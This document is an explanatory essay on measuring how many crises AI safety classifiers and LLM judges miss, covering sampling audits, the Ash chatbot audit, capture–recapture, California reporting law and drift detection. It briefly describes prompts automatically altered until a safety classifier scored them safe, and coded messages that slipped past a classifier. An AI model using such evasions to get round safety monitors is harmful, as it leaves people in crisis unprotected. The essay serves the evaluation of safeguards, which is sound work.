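Recall is a clearer measure. Young's totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but roughly a third of the harmful new ones, so its decline was real. Granite Guardian caught about half of the harmful prompts in each set.

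One possible explanation is that Qwen3Guard was trained on the public prompts, or very similar ones. But Young also designed the new prompts to be harder to recognise, so a model that had memorised the benchmarks would do badly on them, and so would a model that was only good at easy prompts. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove memorisation. Granite Guardian's steady recall doesn't show which explanation is right, because that model also got about a third of the harmless prompts wrong. Its answers may have depended too little on the content for the prompts' difficulty to affect its recall.

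Another two-by-two test, with published and unpublished prompts at two levels of difficulty, could separate the effect of memorisation from that of difficulty. The most useful addition would be unpublished prompts that are as easy as the public ones. If Qwen3Guard caught 90% of those, memorisation would be an unlikely cause, whereas if it caught only a third, difficulty would be an unlikely cause.

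Testing other models on the same new examples can also help, if those models are good enough. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers tuned the prompt of an LLM judge on 540 labelled texts, froze it, and then labelled 108 new texts chosen in a similar way. The original judge, DeepSeek, had a chance-corrected agreement with people of 0.555 on the first set and 0.350 on the new texts. With the same prompt, the agreement of four other judge set-ups changed by no more than 0.05, which makes it unlikely that the new texts were harder. The researchers suspect overfitting, but they didn't report DeepSeek's results with the untuned prompt, so the comparison can't show whether tuning made it worse.

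### A search without fresh examples

In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) searched for the best safety settings for a chatbot among 48 combinations of four optional safety instructions and three filter modes. An automatic search tested settings on 10 prompts from each of three collections, then rescored the best five settings on 50 prompts from each. A separate comparison tested all 48 combinations on 50 prompts from each collection.

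Abdulkadir tested the chatbot with no safety settings, which is the right baseline. But he kept no examples back for a final test, so nobody can estimate the selection gap. All the tests used single messages, so they can't show a loss in long conversations.

The samples were also too small to rank the settings. With 10 prompts, one changed verdict moves a rate by 10 points. Even the results with 50 prompts look noisy. The "mild" filter replaced a response with a refusal if a classifier gave it a harm score of at least 0.5, while the "strict" filter required 0.8, so the mild filter blocked more. Yet without safety instructions, the measured success rate of requests for malicious code was 44% with the mild filter and 38% with the strict one, a difference of three prompts out of 50.

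A more basic problem is that the same classifier filtered the responses and judged the results. If it gives a harmful response a low score, the response passes the filter and then counts as safe. Abdulkadir acknowledges this shared blind spot, but the scores seem to have had another fault. Without a filter, the classifier labelled 48% of the exchanges about malicious code as harmful. If the classifier used the mild filter's cut-off of 0.5 for judging too, that filter should have replaced nearly all of those responses with refusals, but the rate fell only to 44%. The classifier reads the user's request together with the response, so it may have labelled many refusals as harmful because of the request.

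A company would repeat the mistake if it tested its crisis classifier on live conversations that the classifier itself had labelled. Labels from a second judge built on the same language model would be only a little better, since that judge would probably miss many of the same crises.

### A tuned judge with a sealed test set

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) designed their tests more carefully in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They studied LLM judges that look for facts missing from an AI-written medical note by comparing it with the transcript of the consultation. For their main tuning experiment, they divided 112 consultations into three groups. The optimiser GEPA used mistakes on 45 to improve the prompts, used 20 to choose between prompts, and had no access to the other 47. The researchers scored the original prompts on those 47 before the search began.

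The team measured how often a judge scored a note with a missing fact below the same note with the fact included. For a judge that checked the facts one by one, the winning prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original on the consultations used to choose it, but 2.3 points lower on the sealed ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. The team had decided in advance to adopt a new prompt only if it beat the original on the sealed set, so they kept the original.

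An earlier search used a looser rule. The version it selected raised false alarms on 2 of 22 complete notes (9.1%), and then on 21.9% of complete notes from new consultations. Two out of 22 is compatible with a true rate of up to 29%, so the 9.1% figure was not a reliable forecast of the rate on new consultations.

A change of source can also undo a good result, and a sealed test set from the old source can't reveal this. With the same prompt and more room for the judge to reason, 90% to 94% of the complete notes in the main test set received a perfect score of 10, so flagging everything below 10 caused few false alarms. Among notes from commercial products that a panel had cleared, only 55.8% received a 10, so the same threshold would have flagged about 44% of them.

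### Rules for splitting and reporting

All of one person's messages belong on the same side of a split. Suppose the man who gave away his dog sent several messages, and some are in the tuning set and others in the held-out set. A prompt line written to catch him would then raise both scores without helping anyone else. Fox and colleagues kept each consultation together for this reason, since notes from one consultation share a transcript. Several messages from one person also contain less information than the same number from different people:

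*effective number of crises = messages / (1 + (messages per person − 1) × ρ)*

Here ρ is the correlation between the classifier's errors on messages from the same person. If ten people sent five crisis messages each and ρ is 0.5, the 50 messages provide only about as much information as 17 independent ones.

Examples collected together share habits of wording and labelling, and later conversations may involve a new chatbot or new slang. A test on a different source and a later month is therefore closer to real use, but it mixes the selection gap, which comes from tuning, with the shift gap, which comes from new conversations. To separate the two, a developer needs one held-out set of conversations from different people but the same source and period as the tuning set, and another from later live conversations.

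Someone who isn't tuning the classifier should keep the final test set and log every use of it, including the version scored and who saw the result, since every score can influence the next version. The log should also record how many versions the developer tried on the tuning set, because nobody can estimate the gain from selection noise without that number. In one setting with 100 examples, Giummarra and colleagues estimated that the best of nine candidates would gain a median of 2.6 points from selection noise alone, and more than 4.6 points one time in twenty.

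Developers should report recall separately by depth and by explicitness, because average recall can change when only the mix of crises does. Suppose a classifier catches 94% of explicit statements and 60% of hints in both the old source and live conversations. If 90% of the crises in the old source are explicit but only 40% of the live ones are, recall falls from 0.91 to 0.74 although the classifier is no worse at either kind. The developer would then need to improve how the classifier handles hints, and shortening the conversations wouldn't help. Developers should also report the number of crises behind each figure, since catching 9 out of 10 is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 0.56 to almost 1.

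Ratings of explicitness can introduce the same bias that Engstrom and colleagues found in ImageNet. If most live crises are only hinted at, a fair number of those a reader marks as explicit will really be hints, and recall on the ones marked explicit will look too low. A second reader who rates the same messages independently can show how often this happens.

Developers should run both the tuned and untuned versions several times in each of these tests. Fox and colleagues ran one untuned judge three times on the same sealed notes, and its score ranged from 0.531 to 0.649. A developer who ran each version only once could easily mistake a difference of that size for an effect of tuning.

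## How missed cases can be found and counted

Experts can read a random sample of live conversations, flagged or not, and count the dangerous ones the classifier missed. Some people doubt that a company can know its classifier's recall this way, because danger is rare and nobody reads most unflagged conversations. When OpenAI published its estimates of suicidal talk on ChatGPT, it warned that small differences in measurement can significantly change the numbers for events this uncommon. The dispute is about how many conversations experts would have to read, and whether less laborious methods can replace some of that reading.

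### The audit of 20,000 Ash conversations

*Beyond Simulations* tested this on Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Four of the paper's six authors work for the company. Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot is trained to give out crisis lines such as 988, the US suicide hotline. Separately, a safety classifier scans the user's messages and shows a banner with crisis resources when it detects a risk of suicide or self-harm.

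The team randomly drew 10,000 sessions from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. An LLM judge evaluated each session four times. If the judge flagged a session often enough and the classifier had not flagged it, two psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Judge runs, out of four, needed for a flag | 1 | 3 |
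| Sessions the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Flagged sessions the classifier had also caught | 300 | 156 |
| Sessions sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Sessions in which clinicians confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed sessions without crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

Clinicians confirmed 80 sessions that the classifier had missed, and in 77 of them the chatbot gave crisis resources. The other three sessions all concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. One user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of a session. Another promised the chatbot they would contact someone but got no hotline number. The third wanted to cut themselves, calmed down during the conversation and later praised the chatbot for it. The audit counts a session as a failure whenever nobody offered crisis resources, a rule that is easy to apply but doesn't measure whether the conversation helped.

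### Three failures and three denominators

The same three failures can look negligible or worrying, depending on what they are divided by.

| Denominator | Failure rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 sampled sessions | 0.015% | Known failures among all conversations, most of them harmless |
| 800 sessions the judge flagged | 0.38% | Known failures among sessions that looked risky to the judge |
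| 80 confirmed crises the classifier missed | 3.75% | How often the chatbot also failed when the classifier did |

*Beyond Simulations* emphasizes the 0.38% figure most, but it is the hardest of the three to interpret. The 800 sessions include 456 that the classifier had already caught and 264 that clinicians found harmless. They also combine two thresholds, since 576 sessions needed one flag and 224 needed three. More false alarms from the judge would enlarge the denominator and lower the failure rate without protecting anyone.

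The researchers defined their main measure as the share of confirmed crises in which neither safeguard provided resources. Nobody can calculate that share exactly, because clinicians didn't read the 456 sessions that the classifier caught. If all of those were real crises, the share is 3 out of 536, or 0.56%. If none were, it is 3 out of 80, or 3.75%.

### Why clinicians read less in December

The number of judge runs that had to flag a session for review rose from one to three because the September rule produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep reading. The change raised the share of reviewed sessions with a confirmed risk from 16% in September to 51% in December. But in December nobody read the sessions that the judge had flagged only once or twice.

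To check whether this was safe, the researchers went back to the 318 September sessions with one or two flags. They found no failures and calculated that the true failure rate in this group is probably below 0.94%. However, clinicians read only the sessions that the classifier had missed, so they can't have read all 318.

The published totals imply that clinicians read between 18 and 273 sessions with one or two flags. In September, 258 sessions had three or four flags. If the classifier missed all 258, only 18 of the 276 sessions sent to clinicians had one or two flags. The number can't exceed 273, because the three known failures each had at least three flags.

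The 0.94% can still be right as an upper limit on the share of users who got no crisis resources at all, because users whose sessions the classifier caught saw the banner. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when the classifier misses someone. If clinicians read only 18 of the sessions the classifier missed, the chatbot could have failed in up to 15% of such cases. The paper also doesn't report how many of September's 45 confirmed misses had only one or two flags, which a company would need to know before raising the threshold.

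### Six crises in a blinded sample

An audit that starts from flags suffers from verification bias, so the researchers also drew 600 of the 20,000 sessions at random. Clinicians read them without knowing how either system had classified them, and found six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge had flagged each of the six in at least three runs, so its measured recall was 100%.

Six cases can't establish much. If the judge's true recall is r, it catches all six with probability r⁶. The lower end of the 95% interval is the value of r at which this probability is only 2.5%:

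*r⁶ = 0.025, so r = 0.54*

The judge's true recall could therefore be anywhere from 54% to 100%. This range applies to the judge, which the researchers used for the audit, and not to the classifier that protects users. The paper doesn't report how many of the six the classifier caught.

The chatbot gave crisis resources in all six sessions, so there were no failures in the 600. When researchers see no events at all, they often use the rule of three to set an upper limit. If the true failure rate is q, the probability of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − q)ⁿ. The upper limit is the q at which this probability falls to 5%:

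*n × ln(1 − q) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3*

For small q, ln(1 − q) is almost exactly −q, so

*q ≈ 3 / n*

With 600 conversations, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.5%. Only 1% of the sampled conversations contained a crisis, so a failure rate of 0.5% across all conversations could mean that the chatbot fails half of the people in danger. Calculated from the six crises alone, the upper limit is 39% at the same level of confidence.

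The researchers also estimated the total number of failures, including any the judge missed. They divided the three known failures by the lowest plausible recall, 0.54, which gives about 5.5 failures in 20,000 sessions. This assumes that the chatbot fails no more often in crises the judge misses than in crises the judge catches. But both are language models, and a hint too faint for one may well be too faint for the other, so the real number could be higher. The estimate also treats the three failures as an exact count, although another 20,000 sessions might easily have contained one or seven.

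### How large an audit sample must be

The equation for the six crises also gives the number of crises an audit must contain. If r is the lowest acceptable recall, solving rⁿ = 0.025 for n gives the number of crises the classifier must catch without a miss. Dividing n by the prevalence of crises gives the average number of random conversations experts would have to read to find that many.

| Lowest recall to be ruled in | Crises needed, all caught | Conversations at 1% prevalence | Conversations at 0.15% prevalence |
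|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17 | 1,700 | 11,300 |
| 90% | 36 | 3,600 | 24,000 |
| 95% | 72 | 7,200 | 48,000 |
| 99% | 368 | 36,800 | 245,000 |

A lower limit of 95% thus requires 72 crises with no misses. Under the one-sided convention behind the rule of three, it would require 59. If the classifier misses one, the audit needs 110 crises, which means about 11,000 conversations at a prevalence of 1% and 73,000 at 0.15%. A sample may contain fewer crises than expected, so a careful company would plan for more conversations.

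One expert spending five minutes on each conversation would need 4,000 hours to read 48,000 conversations, and most audits use at least two readers. A start-up could not afford that, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could. Even a much smaller audit can expose a bad classifier. If the classifier's true recall is 50%, an audit that finds 17 crises will almost certainly include several that the classifier missed.

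The sample size needed depends on prevalence as much as on the target. OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of weekly users. Most users have several conversations a week, so the share of conversations is probably lower and the sample would have to be larger. Crises are more common on a mental health chatbot like Ash, so an audit there needs a smaller sample.

### Reading more where misses are likely

A company whose staff already review flagged conversations can save work by sampling only the unflagged ones. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, describe how to do this for social media posts. To calculate recall, they estimate the number of correct flags from a sample of flagged items. The number of misses is the number of unflagged items multiplied by the share that are harmful, and estimating that share needs a very large sample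 when it is small. By their calculation, estimating a share of 1 in 100 to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,500 random items, and a share of 1 in 1,000 takes about 96,000.

Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling, which divides the unflagged items into groups by their classifier score and samples each group separately. If group h contains N items, and readers find k harmful ones among the n they read, then

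*estimated misses = sum over all groups of N × k / n*

The estimate is right on average even if the scores are poor, because people make the final decision in every group. Good scores only make it more precise. The best plan reads each group in proportion to

*N × √(p × (1 − p))*

where p is the share of harmful items in the group. Nobody knows p in advance, so readers first label a small pilot sample from each group. Wei and colleagues add one imaginary harmful item and one imaginary harmless item to each pilot sample, so that the plan never skips a group just because the pilot found nothing there.

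Suppose a classifier leaves 990,000 conversations unflagged and 300 of them are crises. Experts can read 10,000.

| Classifier's score | Unflagged conversations | Missed crises | Conversations to read | Crises the experts can expect to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 200 | 1,710 | 34 |
| Middling | 80,000 | 80 | 3,100 | 3 |
| Near zero | 900,000 | 20 | 5,190 | 0.1 |

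A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about three crises, and the estimate of 300 misses would have a standard error of 172. The stratified sample would contain about 37 crises and reduce the standard error to 82. To get that precision from random sampling, the experts would have to read more than four times as many conversations.

In the last row, the experts will probably find nothing among the near-zero scores, but by the rule of three that group could still contain about 520 crises. Stratified sampling is therefore good at counting near misses but much worse at ruling out crises that the classifier scored as harmless. A company that reads only conversations just below the threshold would miss a case like Adam Raine's last photograph, which allegedly scored 0%.

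Importance sampling applies the same idea without groups. Each unflagged conversation gets its own probability of being read, which rises with its score, and each crisis found is weighted by the inverse of that probability:

*estimated misses = sum over the crises found of 1 / probability of being read*

With the reading plan in the table, a crisis found just below the threshold would count as about 6 crises, and one found among the near-zero scores would count as 173, so a single surprising find can change the whole estimate. Every conversation must have some chance of being read, or the estimate will leave out all the crises like it without any sign of the gap. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) also recommends reading more items from the rare high-scoring range, which gives a narrower confidence interval for the same number of labels. It warns against treating all items on one side of a threshold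 as equally likely to be harmful.

In simulations on news-site comments, the best version of Wei and colleagues' method needed up to half as many labels as random sampling. On six Reddit forums, where they looked for personal attacks that moderators had left up, it needed 15% to 42% fewer. These savings came from material in which attacks made up 1.5% to 7% of the visible comments. When harmful comments were rarer, adding groups didn't help because each group had too few labels for a good sampling plan.

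Their confidence intervals also look too narrow. For the forum r/legaladvice, they estimate that moderators removed 84% of personal attacks, with an interval of 81% to 86%. But the estimate of misses comes from 400 labelled comments, about six of which were attacks. With so few attacks, the share removed could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 70% to 93%. Even that range is likely too high, because the researchers had to assume that every comment the moderators removed was an attack.

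### Combining a judge's verdicts with expert labels

An LLM judge can read every conversation, though it makes mistakes. Experts make fewer mistakes but can read only a few conversations. Prediction-powered inference combines the two, using the expert sample to correct the judge's total:

*share of crises = share in the expert sample + λ × (judge's flag rate in all conversations − judge's flag rate in the sample)*

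The weight λ determines how far to rely on the judge. At 0, the formula ignores the judge. At 1, it takes the judge's overall flag rate and subtracts the average error found in the sample. The most precise choice is

*λ = covariance of expert labels and judge's verdicts / variance of judge's verdicts*

The Ash figures give a rough example. The judge gave three or four flags to 482 of the 20,000 sessions (2.41%) and to 11 of the 600 in the blinded sample (1.83%). Experts confirmed six of those 11 and found no other crises in the sample. With the best λ, 0.55, the estimated share of crises rises from 1.0% to 1.3%, or about 263 sessions in 20,000, and the standard error falls from 0.41 to 0.28 percentage points. Without the judge, that reduction in error would require more than twice as many expert labels. With λ set to 1, the gain would be small, because the judge raised nearly as many false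 alarms as there were crises.

This estimate also gives a rough idea of the safety classifier's recall, which the paper doesn't report. If there were about 263 crises and the classifier missed at least 80, it caught at most about 70% of them. But the sample had only 11 flagged sessions, so the number of crises is very uncertain, and recall could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. The chatbot's own responses evidently provided much of the protection for users.

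The standard error is calculated as if the judge missed no crises, because the experts found none among the 589 sampled sessions with fewer than three flags. By the rule of three, up to 0.5% of such sessions could still contain one, which would add about 100 crises across the 20,000. Reducing this uncertainty requires experts to read more of the sessions that the judge considered harmless.

### Capture–recapture with two detectors

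Ecologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same method works for crises if a company has two detectors and experts confirm what each one finds. Suppose the first detector finds 120 real crises, the second finds 50, and 40 are found by both. The first detector caught 40 of the second one's 50, or 80%. If it catches the same share of all crises, then

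*total crises = 120 × 50 / 40 = 150*

Together the detectors found 120 + 50 − 40 = 130 different crises, so both missed about 20.

The calculation requires the two detectors to make their mistakes independently, and for language classifiers this is rarely true. Suppose there are really 200 crises, but 50 of them consist of hints that neither detector can recognise. Among the other 150, the detectors behave exactly as before. The counts are still 120, 50 and 40, and the estimate is still 150. In truth both detectors missed 70 crises, not 20, and the first detector's recall is 60%, not 80%. More generally,

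*estimated total ≈ true total × (p₁ × p₂) / p₁₂*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of all crises that each detector catches, and p₁₂ is the share that both catch. When the detectors tend to catch the same crises, p₁₂ is larger than p₁ × p₂ and the estimate is too low.

*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) used capture–recapture on two text classifiers, although its subject is betting markets and not safety. The researchers wanted to know whether a keyword search had missed markets about Africa or Latin America. In a random sample of 2,000 markets, both classifiers flagged 30, the keyword search alone flagged 19, and a second classifier based on meaning flagged 26 more. They used a version of the formula that corrects for small samples:

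*total = (49 + 1) × (56 + 1) / (30 + 1) − 1 ≈ 91*

Since the classifiers had found 75 markets between them, this implies that both missed about 16 others. But the researchers acknowledge that the classifiers' results were positively correlated, so the true number is probably higher. Reading the results mattered more than the formula, because 24 of the 26 markets that only the second classifier had flagged were about sports or otherwise irrelevant. A company that didn't read the results would count false alarms as missed crises.

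Capture–recapture would suit the Ash audit, but the paper doesn't report how many crises the classifier found and the judge missed. It does report how many the judge found and the classifier missed. The experts would also have to confirm the sessions that both systems flagged.

Choosing very different detectors reduces the bias. One Ash user had invented a code in which shapes stood for suicidal thoughts or self-harm and colours for the level of risk. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier didn't flag the messages because they never mentioned harm explicitly, but the chatbot recognised the code and gave crisis resources.

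The prompt for the audit's judge treats a user's explicit promise not to act on suicidal thoughts as a strong reason not to flag. If the classifier has learned a similar rule, both will miss people who deny their intent. The prompt also included a statement that the detection system had not flagged the session, although another line left open whether it had. A second detector should not be given the first one's verdict, because that could bias it towards agreeing.

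With three or more detectors, statisticians can test whether some pairs agree more often than they would by chance and adjust the estimate. They still can't count crises that every detector misses for the same reason.

### Reports, complaints and lawsuits

People outside the company sometimes discover a missed crisis. A parent may find the chats on a phone, or a user may complain that the chatbot ignored a plea for help. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) shows how a platform can use confirmed reports of this kind to set an upper limit on recall. If the platform correctly caught T cases, reviewers confirmed C reports of missed ones, and at most a share δ of those confirmations are mistaken, then

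*recall ≤ T / (T + (1 − δ) × C)*

If a classifier catches 100 crises and another 50 are confirmed as missed, its recall can't be above 67%, assuming no confirmation is mistaken. This limit doesn't require a random sample. It holds even if few people report misses, but it is then too high to be useful.

T must include every harmful case that the platform caught by any route. If human moderators and a second classifier caught another 400 crises, the limit for the whole system is 500 out of 550, or 91%. An auditor who overlooked those 400 would accuse the company of a much worse failure than the evidence supports. An auditor evaluating only the first classifier must instead count the 400 as its misses, except any it also flagged.

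Reports are likely to be scarcer for chatbots than for social media. Many readers can report a threatening public post, but a private chat usually has only one reader, who may be in no state to complain. Families may learn of the conversation only after a death. If a large chatbot caught a million crises a year and a hundred misses were proven, recall could be at most 99.99%, but it could also be far lower.

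Lawsuits are even rarer, but they can reveal details that no survey would. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods that he used. If the classifier scores in their complaint are accurate, the classifier did miss the photograph, but the larger failure came after the system had flagged hundreds of other messages. Lawsuits can therefore show engineers what kind of case to look for, but they can't show how often such cases are missed, because families sue over the worst outcomes, not over crises that passed unnoticed.

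A California law signed in September 2026 and named after Adam will make such reports easier. Starting in July 2027, any company that lets children use companion chatbots must give third parties a way to report safety incidents directly to the company. The state's attorney general must set up a public complaints system by January 2028, as the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant chats for at least three years. Investigators could then check whether the classifier flagged them.

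### The cost to privacy

Every method of finding hidden misses requires someone to read private conversations, most of which will contain no crisis. If 0.15% of conversations involve a crisis, experts reading a random sample of 48,000 would read about 47,900 harmless ones to find 72 crises. People tell chatbots about affairs, illnesses and debts, and many would object to a stranger reading this, even for a good purpose. If users learn of the audit, some may also stop writing openly, which would make real crises harder to detect.

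The Ash team used only sessions from people who had opted in to research, removed identifying details and didn't publish the transcripts. People who agree to share their conversations may be more trusting or less distressed than those who refuse, and the researchers say they can't estimate missed risk among users who did not consent. A classifier could therefore have excellent recall in the audit but miss many cases among the most guarded users. Removing identifying details also means that a reader who discovers that someone needed help may have no way to reach that person.

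Stratified sampling reduces how many conversations people must read for the same precision, which helps with privacy as well as the budget. Screening conversations with an LLM judge first also reduces this number, but experts still need to read some of those it labelled harmless. A company could also ask a random sample of users for consent, instead of waiting for volunteers, and compare the classifier's flag rate among those who agree with the rate among those who decline. A large difference would suggest that the audit doesn't represent everyone. Similar rates would be only partly reassuring, because the crises that the classifier misses could still differ between the two groups.

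### What California requires companies to count

California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027. They must describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The only number they must report is how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025; California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026), so they do not have to count the cases they missed.

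A count of referrals doesn't show how many people a company missed. Suppose two companies each report 10,000 referrals. One sent 9,000 of them to people in danger and missed 1,000 others, so its recall is 90%. The other sent 1,000 to people in danger and missed 9,000, so its recall is 10%. A company can also double its count by lowering the threshold until the banner appears for people who aren't in danger, such as crime novelists, and the public couldn't tell this from better detection.

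The law does require "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which could encourage companies to do proper audits. But it also limits the annual report to the listed items, so a company that measured its recall would have to publish the result elsewhere.

Adam's Law doesn't close this gap. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) leaves the reporting section of SB 243 unchanged. It adds independent child safety audits, the first due by January 2029, or before launch for chatbots released later. Auditors must describe the company's protective measures and the tests of how well those measures work, but the law sets no minimum sample of unflagged conversations and requires no estimate of missed cases. Companies must publish a high-level summary, while any full report that the attorney general obtains stays confidential. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue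 are exempt until 2032, which may leave out many smaller companion apps.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires social media platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues object that the Act doesn't define accuracy, so each platform can choose the measure that makes its system look best. The keyword filter in their simulation was about 95% accurate but caught only a third of toxic comments. They argue that regulators should interpret the requirement to mean precision and recall, which would require platforms to have people read a sample of the posts their systems didn't flag.

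## How to notice that a deployed classifier has got worse

An audit measures recall during one period, and the classifier may get worse the month after. A full audit every week would cost too much, so companies would like an automatic alarm that goes off before anyone is harmed. The software can store a score for every conversation, but people disagree about whether scores alone can reveal a decline. Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% produces no error message, and that the labels that would expose the drop usually arrive late.

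### Four kinds of change

How to notice the decline depends largely on what has changed. Users may write differently, for example when teenagers adopt a new expression for suicide. The share of conversations that involve suicide risk may change, perhaps after a celebrity's suicide. The company may change its definition of danger, for example by deciding that passive wishes to be dead now deserve a flag. Or the provider may update the model behind an LLM judge, so that the same conversation gets a different verdict.

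If more users are in crisis but they write as people in crisis always have, recall stays the same and precision improves. If people in crisis start using a new expression, recall can fall while the number of flags hardly changes. If the definition of danger changes, so do the correct labels, and recall can fall even though neither the users nor the classifier has changed.

Data often changes in several ways at once. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give the example of a disease that becomes more common in flu season while mutations and vaccines alter its symptoms. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that performance estimates can be inaccurate if they account for only one source of change when another is also present.

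### Comparing new scores with old ones

The standard alarm is a two-sample test, which checks whether two batches of data could have come from the same source. The developer saves the scores from a period when the classifier worked well and compares them with recent ones. For every possible score s, a program computes the share of conversations in each batch that scored s or less, and takes the largest difference:

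*D = maximum over s of |recent share at or below s − earlier share at or below s|*

This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. If D is larger than chance would normally produce, the program raises an alarm.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared tests for detecting changes in the data given to image classifiers. They altered new images and ran the tests on the raw pixels, on compressed versions and on the classifier's outputs. Testing the outputs worked best, detecting 79% of the changes with 10,000 new images and 47% with 100. Changes that affected only a tenth of the images were harder to detect, and even with 10,000 images the tests found just 66% of them.

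The tests can raise an alarm over a harmless change. They found a difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training images lean slightly to the right, but this did no damage. To tell harmful changes from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues train a second model to distinguish new examples from old ones. People then label the examples that this model is most confident are new, and check whether the original classifier gets them right. For a harm classifier, clinicians would read the conversations least like the old ones, whether or not the classifier had flagged them.

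Leong tested the Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarm on four safety classifiers by replacing harmless prompts with mostly harmful ones. In 87% of 800 runs, the alarm went off after this change and did not go off on a matching stream without it. But the change was drastic. When Leong simulated a smaller one, about 20% of the traffic had to be different before the alarm worked reliably. A CUSUM test, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect a change in 4% of the traffic after about 930 messages. If 0.15% of conversations involve a crisis, a change in all of them would still be far below either limit.

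Ordinary variety in harmless traffic also causes false alarms. After Leong mixed in other sources, such as creative writing and computer code, the share of unchanged streams with a false alarm rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on representative traffic reduced it to 2.6%. With CUSUM, one run of an experiment produced false alarms in about 7% of streams, and another run of the same experiment produced them in nearly all streams.

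### When a new phrase scores as harmless

Suppose a classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 processes 100,000 conversations a week, 150 of them crises. It flags 135 crises and about 999 harmless conversations, 1,134 in total. Then a fifth of the people in crisis start using a phrase that the classifier scores near zero. It now catches 108 crises, so recall has dropped to 0.72, but total flags have dropped by only 27, to 1,107. Chance alone typically moves a count of this size by about 34.

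A two-sample test would do no better. The 30 conversations with the new phrase can change D by at most 0.0003, but D must reach about 0.006 for a difference between two batches of 100,000 scores to be significant at the 5% level. If the 30 crises come from new users instead, the number of flags doesn't fall, but recall still drops to 0.75.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged that inputs can change while a classifier's outputs stay the same, but they expected this to be extremely rare unless someone attacks the system. It can also happen without an attack when someone describes a rare crisis in a phrase unfamiliar to the classifier.

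One of Leong's experiments shows the same blind spot. He took 22 harmful prompts that an automated attack had altered until one classifier scored them as safe. An alarm based on that classifier's scores detected them in 2 of 40 runs. Another classifier gave most of them high scores, and an alarm based on its scores detected them in 14 of 40 runs. A second classifier with different weaknesses can therefore help, though a test on 22 computer-altered prompts is weak evidence of how often it would recognise new slang.

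Monitoring topics or groups separately also helps if the scores do change. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a drop in a chatbot's quality that affected only one topic. A single test on all topics together never detected the drop, while separate tests for each topic did. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) track attacks on particular groups separately from changes in online comments as a whole. Their most relevant monitor measures the share of all comments that are toxic but that the classifier missed. It needs true labels, which they had because their experiments used old data.

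### Estimates without new labels

A rise in flags may mean that more people are in crisis. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, show how to estimate the new prevalence from the classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often it flags each type of case. For a yes-or-no classifier, their method amounts to

*prevalence = (flag rate − (1 − specificity)) / (recall + specificity − 1)*

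After measuring recall and specificity once on labelled examples, the developer needs only the flag rate. The formula correctly gives 0.15% for the 1,134 flags from before the new phrase appeared.

The method requires that the labelled examples include every type of case and that the classifier can tell the types apart to some degree. Its strongest assumption is that each type still looks the same. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia outbreak, which makes the disease more common but doesn't necessarily change how it looks on an X-ray. The new phrase breaks this assumption. With 1,107 flags, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.12%, so the company would conclude that a fifth fewer people are in crisis when the classifier is actually missing more of them.

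When crises are rare, the prevalence estimate is also sensitive to small changes in specificity. If specificity falls from 0.990 to 0.989, the estimated prevalence rises from 0.15% to 0.26%, although the number of crises hasn't changed.

Another approach estimates accuracy from the classifier's confidence. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, first measure accuracy on labelled examples. If it is 92%, they find the confidence level that 92% of those examples exceed. They then estimate accuracy on new, unlabelled examples as the share that exceed the same level.

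Garg and colleagues' method for estimating a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled data worked better than earlier methods on nearly all their datasets. Its estimates were off by an average of 1.6 percentage points on Amazon reviews, about 7 on online comments labelled for toxicity, and 7 to 18 on new images of subtypes that were absent from the training data. Garg and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can work for every change, because the same unlabelled data are compatible with different true labels.

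For a harm classifier, the larger problem is that the method estimates accuracy, which barely changes when the classifier misses rare crises. The method also counts a crisis as a correct answer if the classifier confidently scores it as harmless.

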